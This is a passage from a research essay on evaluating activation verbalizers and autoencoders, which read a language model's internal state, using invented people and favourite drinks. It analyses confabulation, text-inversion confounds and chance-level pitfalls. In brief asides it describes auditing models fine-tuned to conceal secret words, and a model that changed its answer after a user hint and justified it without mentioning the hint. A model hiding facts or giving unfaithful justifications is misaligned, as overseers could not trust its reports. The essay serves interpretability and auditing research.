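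Scores fell further, especially for the LatentQA verbalizer, when the question suggested a wrong answer, whether tentatively ("I think...") or firmly ("must be..."). That verbalizer was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a familiar country such as the United States than about a less familiar one such as Ukraine. Gravos Brixuna is an invented name and even less familiar, so if a question mentions one drink, a verbalizer may well give that drink as its answer.

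Yes/no questions have to mention a drink. Bauer and colleagues found that verbalizers based on Qwen often answered "no" whatever the question, which can hide what they have read. On a test for flattery, one was right only 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" did vary with the right answer. For the drinks, the researcher can calculate

$$m = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{AUC} = P\left(m_{\text{drinker}} > m_{\text{other}}\right)$$

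The AUC is the probability that a random brulvane drinker gets a higher $m$ than a random person who prefers something else. It is 0.5 if the verbalizer cannot distinguish the two groups, even if it answers "no" for everyone. It was 0.83 on the flattery test.

As with the probe's layer, the researcher should make all these choices using only some of the people, say 40 of the 200, and report the result for the others.

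### Confabulation

Verbalizers often produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. One of their texts was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer's description wrongly stated that the text mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text, as this one was. Claims were more often true when they were about themes rather than details, and when they came up at several neighbouring tokens rather than once. A favourite drink is a detail, and a short sentence about Gravos has few tokens at which it could come up.

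Confabulation stayed about the same during training. The researchers had expected it to fall, because deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Given only the descriptions, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time, yet the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

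Names seem particularly difficult. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

These percentages measure agreement with the input text. If a verbalizer correctly reported that Gravos likes brulvane, the report would count as unsupported because "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not mention it. With taught facts, a researcher can tell a correct report like this from a confabulation.

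#### Why the training tolerates it

Lek and colleagues identify one weakness in the reward. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that a description $z$ could refer to, each scaled to length 1, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

A description lowers the reconstruction error only if it changes the average of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a description narrows four directions, up, down, left and right, to just left and right. This is useful information, but the average is zero in both cases, so the error doesn't change. An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise, so knowing that the answer is left or right now helps. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation, but it can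 still reward unsupported claims.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points to another weakness. Training compares the reconstruction with one activation but does not test whether a rival description would fit just as well. He examined this in one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to rebuild an activation from each of two descriptions and choosing the description whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation.

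The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons against a version of itself with a single claim changed to something false. With a standard error of 6.7 points, this is not clearly better than 50%. Private codes between the two models do not seem to be the cause, since rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference.

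An important limitation of this test is that Denamganaï took the verbalizer's own description as the true one. If it was as unreliable as those Lek and colleagues studied, many of its other claims were also false. Using invented people would avoid this problem, because the researcher would know which description is true. She could write "Gravos Brixuna, who likes brulvane" and nine versions with the other drinks, then see which one brings the reconstructor closest to the activation. Chance accuracy would be 10%. The drinks test also depends on distinguishing one drink from another, so a verbalizer that identifies the general subject of every activation could still fail it.

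#### Keeping only consistent answers

Asking the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers can reduce false answers. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in the secret-word test and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the questions. The remaining correct answers covered about 18% of all the questions, so the filter discarded more than half of the verbalizer's correct answers.

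That tradeoff may suit an auditor who needs a few reliable answers. In the drinks test, the researcher should report the share of people she kept and, as in the recall check, recalculate the chance level for those people. Agreement also can't correct a consistent mistake, such as answering "brulvane" for everybody.

### Reading other models, and rebuilding the text first

Most of these verbalizers are copies of the model they read. Simply training a different model to do the reading can fail badly. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on LatentQA with Llama's activations, and it got between 0% and 20% right on six kinds of real fact, compared with between 41% and 84% for a Llama verbalizer.

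*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) adds a small network, an adapter, that converts an activation into a series of vectors that the verbalizer can process like words. The adapter first learns to help the verbalizer reproduce the text that led to the activation, while the verbalizer stays fixed. Then both learn to answer questions about such texts. To read another target model, researchers can keep the trained verbalizer and train only a new adapter. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a verbalizer based on the smaller Qwen3-4B did nearly as well as one based on Llama. This could be useful with invented names, because the verbalizer doesn't have to share the target model's prior knowledge.

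In AVPO, the two-model method from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the first model reconstructs the input text and the second answers from that reconstruction. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the mistake was already in the reconstruction.

After ordinary training on reconstruction, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text and train the first model to prefer the better ones. They score each reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of a text $x$ by

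$$R(x,\hat{x}) = \lambda_g\,G(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda_d\,D(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda_a\,A(x,\hat{x})$$

where $G$ and $D$ measure whether a model can answer a general and a detailed question from the reconstruction, and $A$ measures how well its proper names and numbers match. The $\lambda$s are weights that add up to 1.

The paper compares several methods on texts of up to 64 tokens, each reading a single activation from Llama-3.1-8B with a verbalizer based on the same model:

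| Method | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| SelfIE | 0.108 | 0.132 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| LatentQA | 0.422 | 0.527 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| AVPO, reconstruction training only | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| AVPO, after four rounds of preference training | 0.593 | 0.624 |

Training clearly matters, since the two methods without it come last by a wide margin. AVPO's lead is harder to judge because the same model provided the rewards in training and the scores in the test, so AVPO may have learned to produce text that this model scores highly. In addition, 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive after four rounds, up from 0.6% before preference training.

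All these questions are about the input text, and AVPO rewards reproducing that text. A perfect reconstruction from Gravos's activation would contain his name and no drink, and adding brulvane would make it a worse copy of the text. AVPO is therefore better suited to measuring how much of the name an activation preserves than to reading what the target model learned about the person.

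## Ruling out the input text as the source of the answer

If a text mentions paella and the question is which country the dish comes from, a verbalizer can answer "Spain" by text inversion, but the researcher could have learned the same thing by reading the prompt.

Denamganaï makes the general point that reading the text a model processed is enough to settle some claims about the model. A method that reads activations can beat a reader of the text only on the other claims.

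A tester therefore has to check whether her questions can be answered from the text alone. She can first give them to a model that sees only the text. If that model answers them well, she can try to reconstruct the text from the activations, to see whether the text is still available there to a verbalizer. The most direct test keeps the tokens the same and changes the target model's state, but it is usually the hardest to set up.

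### A model that sees only the text

Li and colleagues ran the text-only check on six kinds of real fact, with 3,636 examples in all. They gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text followed by the question, and compared it with a LatentQA verbalizer and Patchscopes. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

Patchscopes averaged only 38% with Llama. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 68%, the verbalizer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The table shows the Llama results. Its last two columns come from the reconstruction check described below.

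| Fact | Text only | LatentQA verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from all activations | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82% | 79% | 31% | 82% | 44% |
| Food's country | 58% | 45% | 21% | 59% | 25% |
| Athlete's position | 59% | 66% | 41% | 58% | 21% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 84% | 73% | 76% | 49% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 32% | 68% | 39% |
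| Star's constellation | 43% | 41% | 28% | 42% | 5% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 38% | 64% | 31% |

The first two columns tie, but the verbalizer did significantly better on both questions about athletes, which make up two-thirds of the examples. If every example counted equally, the verbalizer would lead by about 71% to 66%. (With Ministral, the text-only model would still lead, by 69% to 66%.) The verbalizer may have picked up something that Llama had retrieved about the athletes. Or it may have done better because LatentQA trains a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may not have reached the answer by the 20th token.

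The answer format can badly distort the comparison. On the plain version of PersonaQA, where names suggest countries, the Ministral verbalizer named the right country essentially every time and the text-only model only 3% of the time. Most of the text-only model's responses were refusals or chat that ran past the limit, so the gap is weaker evidence of reading than it appears. The text-only model should get clear instructions to answer in a word or two, or the same training as the verbalizer with text in place of activations.

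Bauer and colleagues tried the second option early in their project. They gave a text-only model all the context up to the point where they took the activations, and it did about as well as the verbalizer, although they don't consider this strong evidence. They point out that the text-only model is a copy of the target model, so it can compute the same activations as it processes the text. This makes it a hard baseline to beat on real facts, because the copy can also use anything the target model learned in its general training.

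#### Which model should read the text

A verbalizer can be more accurate than one reader of the text and less accurate than another. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost all of them Qwen was more accurate when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's own activations than when it read the text itself.

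So the descriptions added something that Qwen did not report from the text alone. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text. The text therefore contained relevant clues that Qwen had missed. To show that a verbalizer found something absent from the text, a researcher should compare it with the strongest available model that reads only the text.

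Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Would this change your answer?*, using an agent based on Opus 4.8 that read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

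The agent saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the output of a tool that reads activations. The tools were an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into simpler features. None of them improved the agent's predictions for either of two target models, whether the agent was based on GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent took the tools' output into account, but that output misled it or left out what mattered about as often as it helped.

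The same kinds of tools have helped agents investigate models that were fine-tuned to hide something. In these cases, however, the hidden fact may appear nowhere in the transcript, so reading the transcript well is less of an advantage.

### Reconstructing the text first

The text-only check shows that the text is enough to answer the questions, but a verbalizer might not be able to recover that text, since the target model might have discarded most of it by the layer in question. Li and colleagues tested whether the text could be recovered by training inversion models to reconstruct it from layer 15 activations.

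The inversion models were trained on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of texts. One version, based on Llama, received every token's activations. Others received only the last token's activation and were based on either Llama or T5-Base, a smaller and older model. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, without any activations.

Reconstructions from all the activations scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases match the original. Reconstructions from a single activation scored only 13 for T5 and 6 for Llama. These reconstructions tended to keep the structure of a sentence but change the details. For example, the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan.

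Answering from the full reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as the original text and the verbalizer. Activations from layer 7 gave the same average. With Ministral, the reconstructions scored 68% and the verbalizer 61%. Text inversion could therefore explain the verbalizer's average score, but not its lead on the athlete questions.

For single activations, the T5 reconstructions scored 31% and Patchscopes scored 38%, but Patchscopes had its usual one attempt per layer. When Li and colleagues gave it a single attempt, using the same layer-15 activation that the inversion models received, its average fell to about 10%. They write that inversion always does better under matched conditions. Their results support this fairly well for Patchscopes, but the LatentQA verbalizer still scored higher than inversion on athletes' positions (68% to 58%) and sports (83% to 76%) when it read only layer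 15.

A successful reconstruction shows only that a verbalizer could have answered by text inversion. The check also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues estimate that training the Llama inversion model takes 96 GPU-hours for all activations and 192 for a single activation. A researcher can skip the check if the text-only model scores at chance, because even an accurate reconstruction would contain no more information than the input text.

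Natural language autoencoders need these checks too, even though they are not trained to predict neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing note that an autoencoder could satisfy its training objective by repeating the input text word for word. They also found that as training went on, the autoencoder's descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period, while its reconstruction of the activations kept improving.

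### Keeping the tokens and changing the state

Suppose two runs of the target model have the same tokens at the positions a verbalizer reads, but the model's state differs. A verbalizer that only recovers those tokens should give the same answer both times.

#### Problems with missing information

*current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test of this kind on Qwen3-32B. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked something the model needed. The complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version only its floor area. The researchers chose 54 phrases from the model's written reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that did not reveal which version the model was working on. They then asked an Activation Oracle whether the model was missing any information.

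| Problem | Words at the point of reading | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The rise from 59% to 78% doesn't establish detection, because the words differed as well as the model's state. When the researchers inserted the words from the complete version into the reasoning about the incomplete one, the difference disappeared, with the oracle giving the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly named what was missing.

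This is good evidence that the oracle's answers depended mostly on the words. It is weaker evidence that the oracle failed to read information in the activations, because the activations at "That means we only need to" may contain no information about the missing width. A probe trained to distinguish the two states could have shown whether they did. In a test with invented names, the recall check at least shows that the target model has learned the association.

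#### Edited reasoning

The researchers also examined why the model reconsiders its reasoning at words such as "Wait". They collected 2,300 of these cases and chose ones where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

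Next, they took cases the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would reconsider for a different reason. The tokens the oracle read stayed the same. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 is 391. In the edited version, it checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer changed to match.

Of 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, kept its original answer in 5 and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle read. In the multiplication example, the text had just mentioned the "units digit".

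The oracle must have used the activations in those eight cases, because the tokens at the positions it read had not changed. But attention carries information about earlier words forward, so the oracle may still have been recovering text from slightly earlier in the input. A better edit would change the model's reason for reconsidering without naming that reason nearby. This is hard to do, and many of the edits the researchers tried stopped the model from reconsidering or gave it an unrelated reason.

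#### Cases where the oracle noticed a difference

The same post includes a more encouraging result. The researchers added a vector representing pirates to the model's activations, so weakly that the reply hardly changed. A language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's output mentioned the sea and a mischievous manner. Text inversion cannot easily explain this. However, a shift of all the activations in one direction may be much easier to detect than a fact about one person.

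Researchers can also change the model's weights and keep the whole prompt the same, as in the experiment with three fine-tuned copies that each conceal a different word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the verbalizer named another copy's word at no more than 2.8% of positions, far less often than the right word, so it was not just naming all three words everywhere.

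Some hidden facts don't rule out text inversion. Besides their secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues ran one in which the prompt contained a secret instruction in base64, a simple text encoding. A verbalizer could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it.

### A reply to the negative results

The oracle also did poorly on two other tests in the post. In one, it had to identify which of Qwen3-32B's responses had been influenced by a hint in the prompt about what the user preferred. Qwen3-32B changed its answer when given such a hint, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. In the other test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. It kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12, even when the answer was 138 or −8,369. It failed even on 1 + 1, which any verbalizer could have answered by recovering the problem.

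Bauer and colleagues attribute some of these failures to how the researchers used and scored the oracle. One reason is the habit of answering "no", which left the original oracle at 50% accuracy on their flattery test (their version of the test with user hints) despite an AUC of 0.83. The other is that the oracle often received too few activations. When they asked it why a model was about to reconsider, the oracle matched a text-only Qwen3-8B when given about 20 activations and did better than it when given 50.

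The first point probably explains the result on user hints. The post also reports an AUC of 0.60, but if the researchers calculated it from yes/no answers, the tendency to answer "no" would have lowered it. The test was also small, with 10 prompts that contained a hint and 10 that did not. If each prompt contributed one response, the standard error would be about 0.13, so a true value of 0.83 is just possible. The post also mentions a probe with an AUC of 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so its score doesn't prove that the oracle missed something.

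The oracle distinguished the responses with an AUC of 0.83, but it may have relied on the text. The hint was in the prompt, and the model's justifications may differ in style when they defend an answer it would not otherwise have given. Researchers should test a strong text-only reader on the same responses before concluding that the oracle read the model's state.

The second point partly explains the low score on reconsidered reasoning, where the oracle received activations from only a few tokens. Because the comparison included a text-only model, the result with 50 activations suggests that the oracle provided at least more information than a model as weak as Qwen3-8B could get from the text alone.

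Neither point explains the arithmetic failures. Those were not yes-or-no questions, and the oracle failed even when it was given the activations of the whole prompt. The post mentions that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers did not check this.

The result on missing information also mostly stands. The oracle answered more than half the time that information was missing, so the problem was not a habit of answering "no". An AUC might reveal shifts in its probabilities that did not change the classification, but the oracle still never named the missing information.

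The result of the edit experiment also still holds, though it tested only 15 cases and an early oracle. Bauer and colleagues included a similar test in their benchmark. They gave the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checked whether its answers differed. Their improved oracles did considerably better, which shows that these oracles respond more to the context, but the answers could still differ because the oracles recovered different earlier words.

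### A prompt that contains only a name

With real facts, it is hard to be sure that the text doesn't reveal the answer, because a stronger reader might find a clue that a weaker one missed. The sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no clue to the person's drink, because the drinks are balanced and assigned at random. Even a reader who reconstructed the sentence perfectly would have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing the drink. Opus 4.8 could do no better than Qwen if neither has seen the table or the biographies.

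Li and colleagues repeated their reconstruction check on PersonaQA, using the sentence "My name is" followed by each person's name. The table shows how often a model answered correctly from the reconstructed text.

| Version and activations used | Country | Food | Drink | Music genre | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, one | 13% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Plain, all | 36% | 13% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
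| Shuffled, one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Shuffled, all | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Fantasy, one or all | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the plain version, the name is often enough to guess the country and sometimes the sport. Shuffling the attributes prevents nearly all of these correct guesses, and the Fantasy version prevents the rest. With all the activations, the scores on all six attributes match those of a model given the original sentence, so the reconstruction apparently lost nothing useful.

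The scores of zero for Fantasy are weak evidence because the model had no list of the invented labels to choose from. The researcher should repeat the text-only check with a list of the ten drinks, as with the untaught model, and expect a score near 10%.

She can also search the reconstructions for the drinks. An inversion model trained to copy its input is not rewarded for adding "brulvane" to a sentence about Gravos, and Li and colleagues consider it unlikely that their reconstructions contained anything about the target model beyond the text. If drinks appeared and matched the right people more often than chance, the inversion model would itself have extracted the association from the activations.

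Invented names also make it easy to keep the input text the same while changing the model's internal state. The researcher gives the same sentence to the target model and to the second copy with reassigned drinks, then passes each set of activations to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer reads the association, its answers should match the table for whichever model produced the activations. If it recovers only the name, its answers will not depend on which model produced the activations, so it should do no better than chance on at least one of the tables.

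## Ruling out the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer that recovers the name Mohammad Aziz can infer Pakistan from its own general knowledge, regardless of what the target model has learned. The three versions of PersonaQA help detect this because general knowledge is useful on the plain version, misleading on the shuffled version and useless on the Fantasy version. The target model has learned the biographies in all three versions, so a verbalizer that reads what the target model learned should do about equally well on each.

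### Scores on the three versions

Li and colleagues used a LatentQA verbalizer that had never seen any of the biographies. It received the activations from the usual "My name is" sentence and completed a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". When Llama-3.1-8B was both the target model and the verbalizer, it named the right country for 72% of the people in the plain version, twice the score of a text-only model. It was right 3% of the time in the shuffled version and never in the Fantasy version. Ministral's scores on the same three versions were 100%, 1% and 0%.

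The Fantasy target model could complete most of these facts itself, so the information was there to find. Bad luck is also a poor explanation, because the verbalizer missed all six attributes of all 72 people. On countries alone, a verbalizer that could read 4% of them would still miss all 72 about 5% of the time. Over all 432 questions, though, even a 1% success rate would very probably have produced at least one right answer.

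The drop on the shuffled version is equally informative because its attributes are ordinary words, such as "France" and "skiing", which the verbalizer could easily have produced.

### Swapping the answers

Li and colleagues then compared the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled target model with the plain version's table. The verbalizer named the plain version's country for 94% of the people. The shuffled target model had trained on 500 texts per person and learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbalizer still answered as if he came from Pakistan.

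They also did the reverse, pairing the target model that had learned the plain facts with the shuffled answers. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for a target model that had learned the answers used for scoring, and the second is for one that had learned the other version.

| Answers counted as right | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music genre | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
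| Plain | LatentQA verbalizer | 72 / 94 | 19 / 17 | 1 / 3 | 33 / 49 | 29 / 36 | 42 / 42 |
| Plain | Patchscopes | 17 / 14 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 37 / 39 | 40 / 41 | 42 / 47 |
| Shuffled | LatentQA verbalizer | 3 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 7 | 1 / 7 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 9 | 24 / 22 | 27 / 27 |

If a method were reading what the target model learned from the biographies, the first number in each pair should be clearly higher, but it hardly ever is. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA verbalizer matched the plain answers 33% of the time when the target model had learned them and 40% when it had learned something else. It is unclear why the second figure is higher, but reading should have made the first one higher.

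The swap shows that the answers did not come from the taught facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was relying on its own knowledge of the world, which is likely, but the swap does not quite prove it. The target model is also a Llama model, and it too associated the name with Pakistan before it was taught any biographies. That association may still have been in the activation, so the verbalizer may have been reading the target model's prior knowledge instead of using its own.

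### Thirty-two chances to be right

On the shuffled version, Patchscopes got 24% of the sports and 27% of the board games right. These two scores look like successes because they are significantly higher than the text-only model's.

The scoring rule accounts for most of this, because only one of Patchscopes' 32 outputs has to be right. Suppose there are ten equally common labels and each output names one of them at random, independently of the others. The probability that at least one output is right is then

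$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{32} \approx 0.97$$

so a score of 97% would be no evidence of reading at all.

Real outputs are not independent, because they come from the same activation and the same prompt. Many repeat each other and some contain no label, so the chance level depends on how many different labels the 32 outputs contain. If they contain $d$ of the ten labels on average, and the labels are unrelated to the person, the expected score is $d/10$. For example, a method that mentions three of the ten drinks for everybody would score 30%.

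The researcher cannot know $d$ in advance but can compare the scores with those of repeated guessing. The untaught Llama model, given 32 attempts at each question, scored 19% on both sports and board games, not far below Patchscopes. It scored 7% on music genres and 3% on countries, compared with 10% and 9% for Patchscopes. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the Llama model's longer answers, which the 20-token limit may cut off before they get to the relevant part.

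That explanation is plausible, but the control differs from Patchscopes in several ways. The swapped results are more convincing because only the target model changes. When Patchscopes was applied to a model that had learned the plain facts, it still matched 22% of the shuffled sports and 27% of the shuffled board games. It could therefore achieve almost all of its apparent success with a model that had never learned the answers.

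Counting only one output per person, from a layer chosen in advance, would be simpler. A researcher who keeps all 32 outputs should at least report how many different labels they contain.

### A verbalizer that knows the invented world

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues trained the target model on all 200 people in the extended Fantasy set. They gave the verbalizer some of the knowledge it lacked by training it on biographies of 160 of these people before its usual LatentQA training, then tested it on the remaining 40. They also ran Patchscopes with a copy that had learned about the same 160 people.

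Accuracy rose from zero to between 15% and 33% for the LatentQA verbalizer, depending on the attribute, and to between 18% and 47% for Patchscopes. A verbalizer therefore appears able to read the associations once it is familiar with the invented world.

A second test makes this doubtful. Li and colleagues had the same verbalizers read activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on a Fantasy biography, so the activations could not contain the associations.

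| Attribute | LatentQA verbalizer, taught target | LatentQA verbalizer, untaught target | Patchscopes, taught target | Patchscopes, untaught target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Food | 25% | 45% | 35% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| Music genre | 23% | 23% | 47% | 42% |
| Sport | 15% | 26% | 34% | 35% |
| Board game | 28% | 28% | 43% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 27% | 35% | 37% |

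Both methods did slightly better, on average, with the target model that lacked the information. Repeated guessing could explain all of the Patchscopes scores, since mentioning two to five of the ten labels for every person would produce them.

The LatentQA verbalizer had only one attempt, so its scores need another explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may succeed because it shares the target model's knowledge. But the verbalizer had not learned about the 40 people in the first test, so it could have known the ten drinks but not who liked which. It averaged 24%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common drinks.

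Whether the second test accounts for the excess depends on whose names it used. Li and colleagues describe them as names the verbalizer knows, which suggests people from its training. The verbalizer could then have recovered a name from the activations and recalled the person's attributes from its own weights. This would be a clear example of a verbalizer reporting its own knowledge as if it were the target model's. But this could not have happened with the 40 people in the first test, so the similar scores would be partly a coincidence.

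If the second test did use those 40 people, neither model had learned their attributes. An average of 27% would then mean the answers are much easier to guess than the number of labels suggests, perhaps because some labels are far more common than others. The logistic probe's scores would be in doubt too.

Under either interpretation, the first test is weak evidence that the verbalizer read anything, or that verbalizers must be trained on the same data as the target model to read it. The extra training clearly helped the verbalizer name the right kind of thing, but this doesn't show that it could name the right one for each person.

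A better version of the experiment would test the same verbalizer on the same 40 held-out people with the target model, its untaught version, and the second copy with reassigned drinks. If the verbalizer reads the association, its score against the original table should fall to 10% with either of the other two models.

### Words the verbalizer has never seen

The scores of zero on the original Fantasy set may also mean that the verbalizer could not name what it had read, because it had never seen words like "Veloria". A language model can write a new word by combining tokens it already has, and models that reconstruct text from activations can evidently produce names like Gravos Brixuna. But that name was in the input, so its tokens left traces in the activations, while the name of his country was not in the input. When the target model learned the biographies, it had to learn to associate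 Gravos with some internal pattern for his country and to turn that pattern into the tokens of "Veloria". An ordinary verbalizer has learned neither, so even if it received the pattern, it might be unable to produce the matching word.

The verbalizer also failed in the shuffled version, where the answers were ordinary countries, so unfamiliar words cannot be the whole problem. But in that version the name Mohammad Aziz suggests a wrong answer, which may have masked a weak signal for the right one. Neither version tests whether a verbalizer can read an ordinary attribute of a person whose name gives no hint of it.

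#### Letting the verbalizer choose

A forced choice would answer part of the objection. The researcher lists the ten drinks in the question and asks which one the person likes, so the verbalizer does not have to generate the word without seeing it first. Alternatively, she can leave out the list and calculate the probability the verbalizer assigns to each drink as an answer, which works even if all ten probabilities are tiny.

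The verbalizer will probably favour some words regardless of the person, for example because one resembles a real word. The researcher can correct for this by subtracting each drink's average score over all $n$ people:

$$s_{ik} = \log P(a_k \mid h_i, q) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(a_k \mid h_j, q)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activations of person $i$, $q$ is the question and $a_k$ is the name of drink $k$. She then takes the drink with the highest $s_{ik}$ as the verbalizer's answer for person $i$. If the verbalizer gives "brulvane" a high probability for everyone, the subtraction removes that preference, so the scores measure whether brulvane becomes more likely than usual for the people who like it.

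A score well above 10% would show that the verbalizer was receiving information it could not express in a free answer. A score of 10% would be harder to interpret. The verbalizer might have received nothing, or it might have received the target model's pattern for brulvane but been unable to connect it with the word, even when given the word. A probe can make this connection because it has 16 labelled examples of each drink, while the verbalizer has none.

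#### Giving both models the same words

The researcher can get around this by teaching the words before she teaches the associations:

1. Fine-tune one model on texts that describe the ten drinks and mention no people.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Teach the first copy the biographies. This is the target model.
4. Train the second copy as a verbalizer, using activations from the model in step 1.

Both models have then learned what brulvane is and probably represent it in a similar way, but only the target model has learned who drinks it. The biographies may still change how the target model represents the drinks, so she should check that the verbalizer can recognise the drinks from the target model's activations when they appear in its input.

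This design also separates two kinds of shared knowledge. Li and colleagues' taught verbalizer had both, because it had learned the labels and the facts about 160 people. Knowing the labels is harmless if the researcher uses the right chance level, but knowing the facts about the people in the test makes a right answer uninformative.

### Oracles on the shuffled version

Karvonen and colleagues avoided unfamiliar words by using only the shuffled version, which they consider the most suitable of the three. When they rebuilt it, they moved every value to a different person, so a verbalizer that guesses from the name will usually be wrong.

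For the three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, an untrained copy got about 5% of the open questions right. Activation Oracles did better as the researchers added more kinds of training data, reaching about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the score was 35%, and the choice of training data made no measurable difference.

The improvement from 5% to 14% is too large to be noise if the researchers asked about all six attributes of all 100 people, or 600 questions per model. But it may not come entirely from reading the activations. Training also teaches an oracle to give short, direct answers, which can be right by luck. Many attributes belonged to only three to five people, so naming one of those for everyone would score 3% to 5%. If 20 people shared a favourite sport, however, always naming that sport would score 20% on the sports questions. An untrained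 copy that rambles or repeats the question might score lower than such guessing would. The fine-tuned models' activations may also contain general traces of the biographies, which could lead an oracle toward attributes that are common in the dataset.

Running the same oracle on the original model would give a better baseline than using an untrained copy of the oracle. If the oracle scored 5% on the original model and 14% on the fine-tuned one, its answers would have to depend on something the target model learned in fine-tuning. Comparing those answers with reshuffled tables would then show whether they depended on the person.

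Haiku's 35% is the most impressive of these results, but its oracle was trained differently. The researchers updated all of the oracle's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones, took activations from one middle layer, and trained it to predict earlier tokens but not later ones. They suggest that the higher score may come from these differences or from how Haiku stored the facts. Knowing which would be useful, because the first explanation would point to a better way to train verbalizers, while the second would mean that some target models are easier to read.

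#### The yes/no version

Karvonen and colleagues' yes/no questions supply the word, so they are a simple forced choice. For all four models, the fully trained oracles clearly beat both the untrained copies and those trained only on LatentQA examples. This result and those from the open questions make it likely that the oracles were reading something about the facts.

Equal numbers of yes and no answers do not guarantee a chance level of 50%, however. Take the unbalanced example in which 65 of 200 people like one drink and 15 like each of the other nine. The researcher asks about each person twice, once with the right drink and once with a wrong drink picked evenly from the other nine. The popular drink appears in 32.5% of the questions whose answer is yes, but in only 7.5% of those whose answer is no. A verbalizer that says yes to the popular drink and no to everything else is right

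$$\frac{0.325 + (1 - 0.075)}{2} = 0.625$$

of the time, or 62.5%, without reading anything. To prevent this, she should ask about each drink equally often for people who like it and people who don't.

### Secret words

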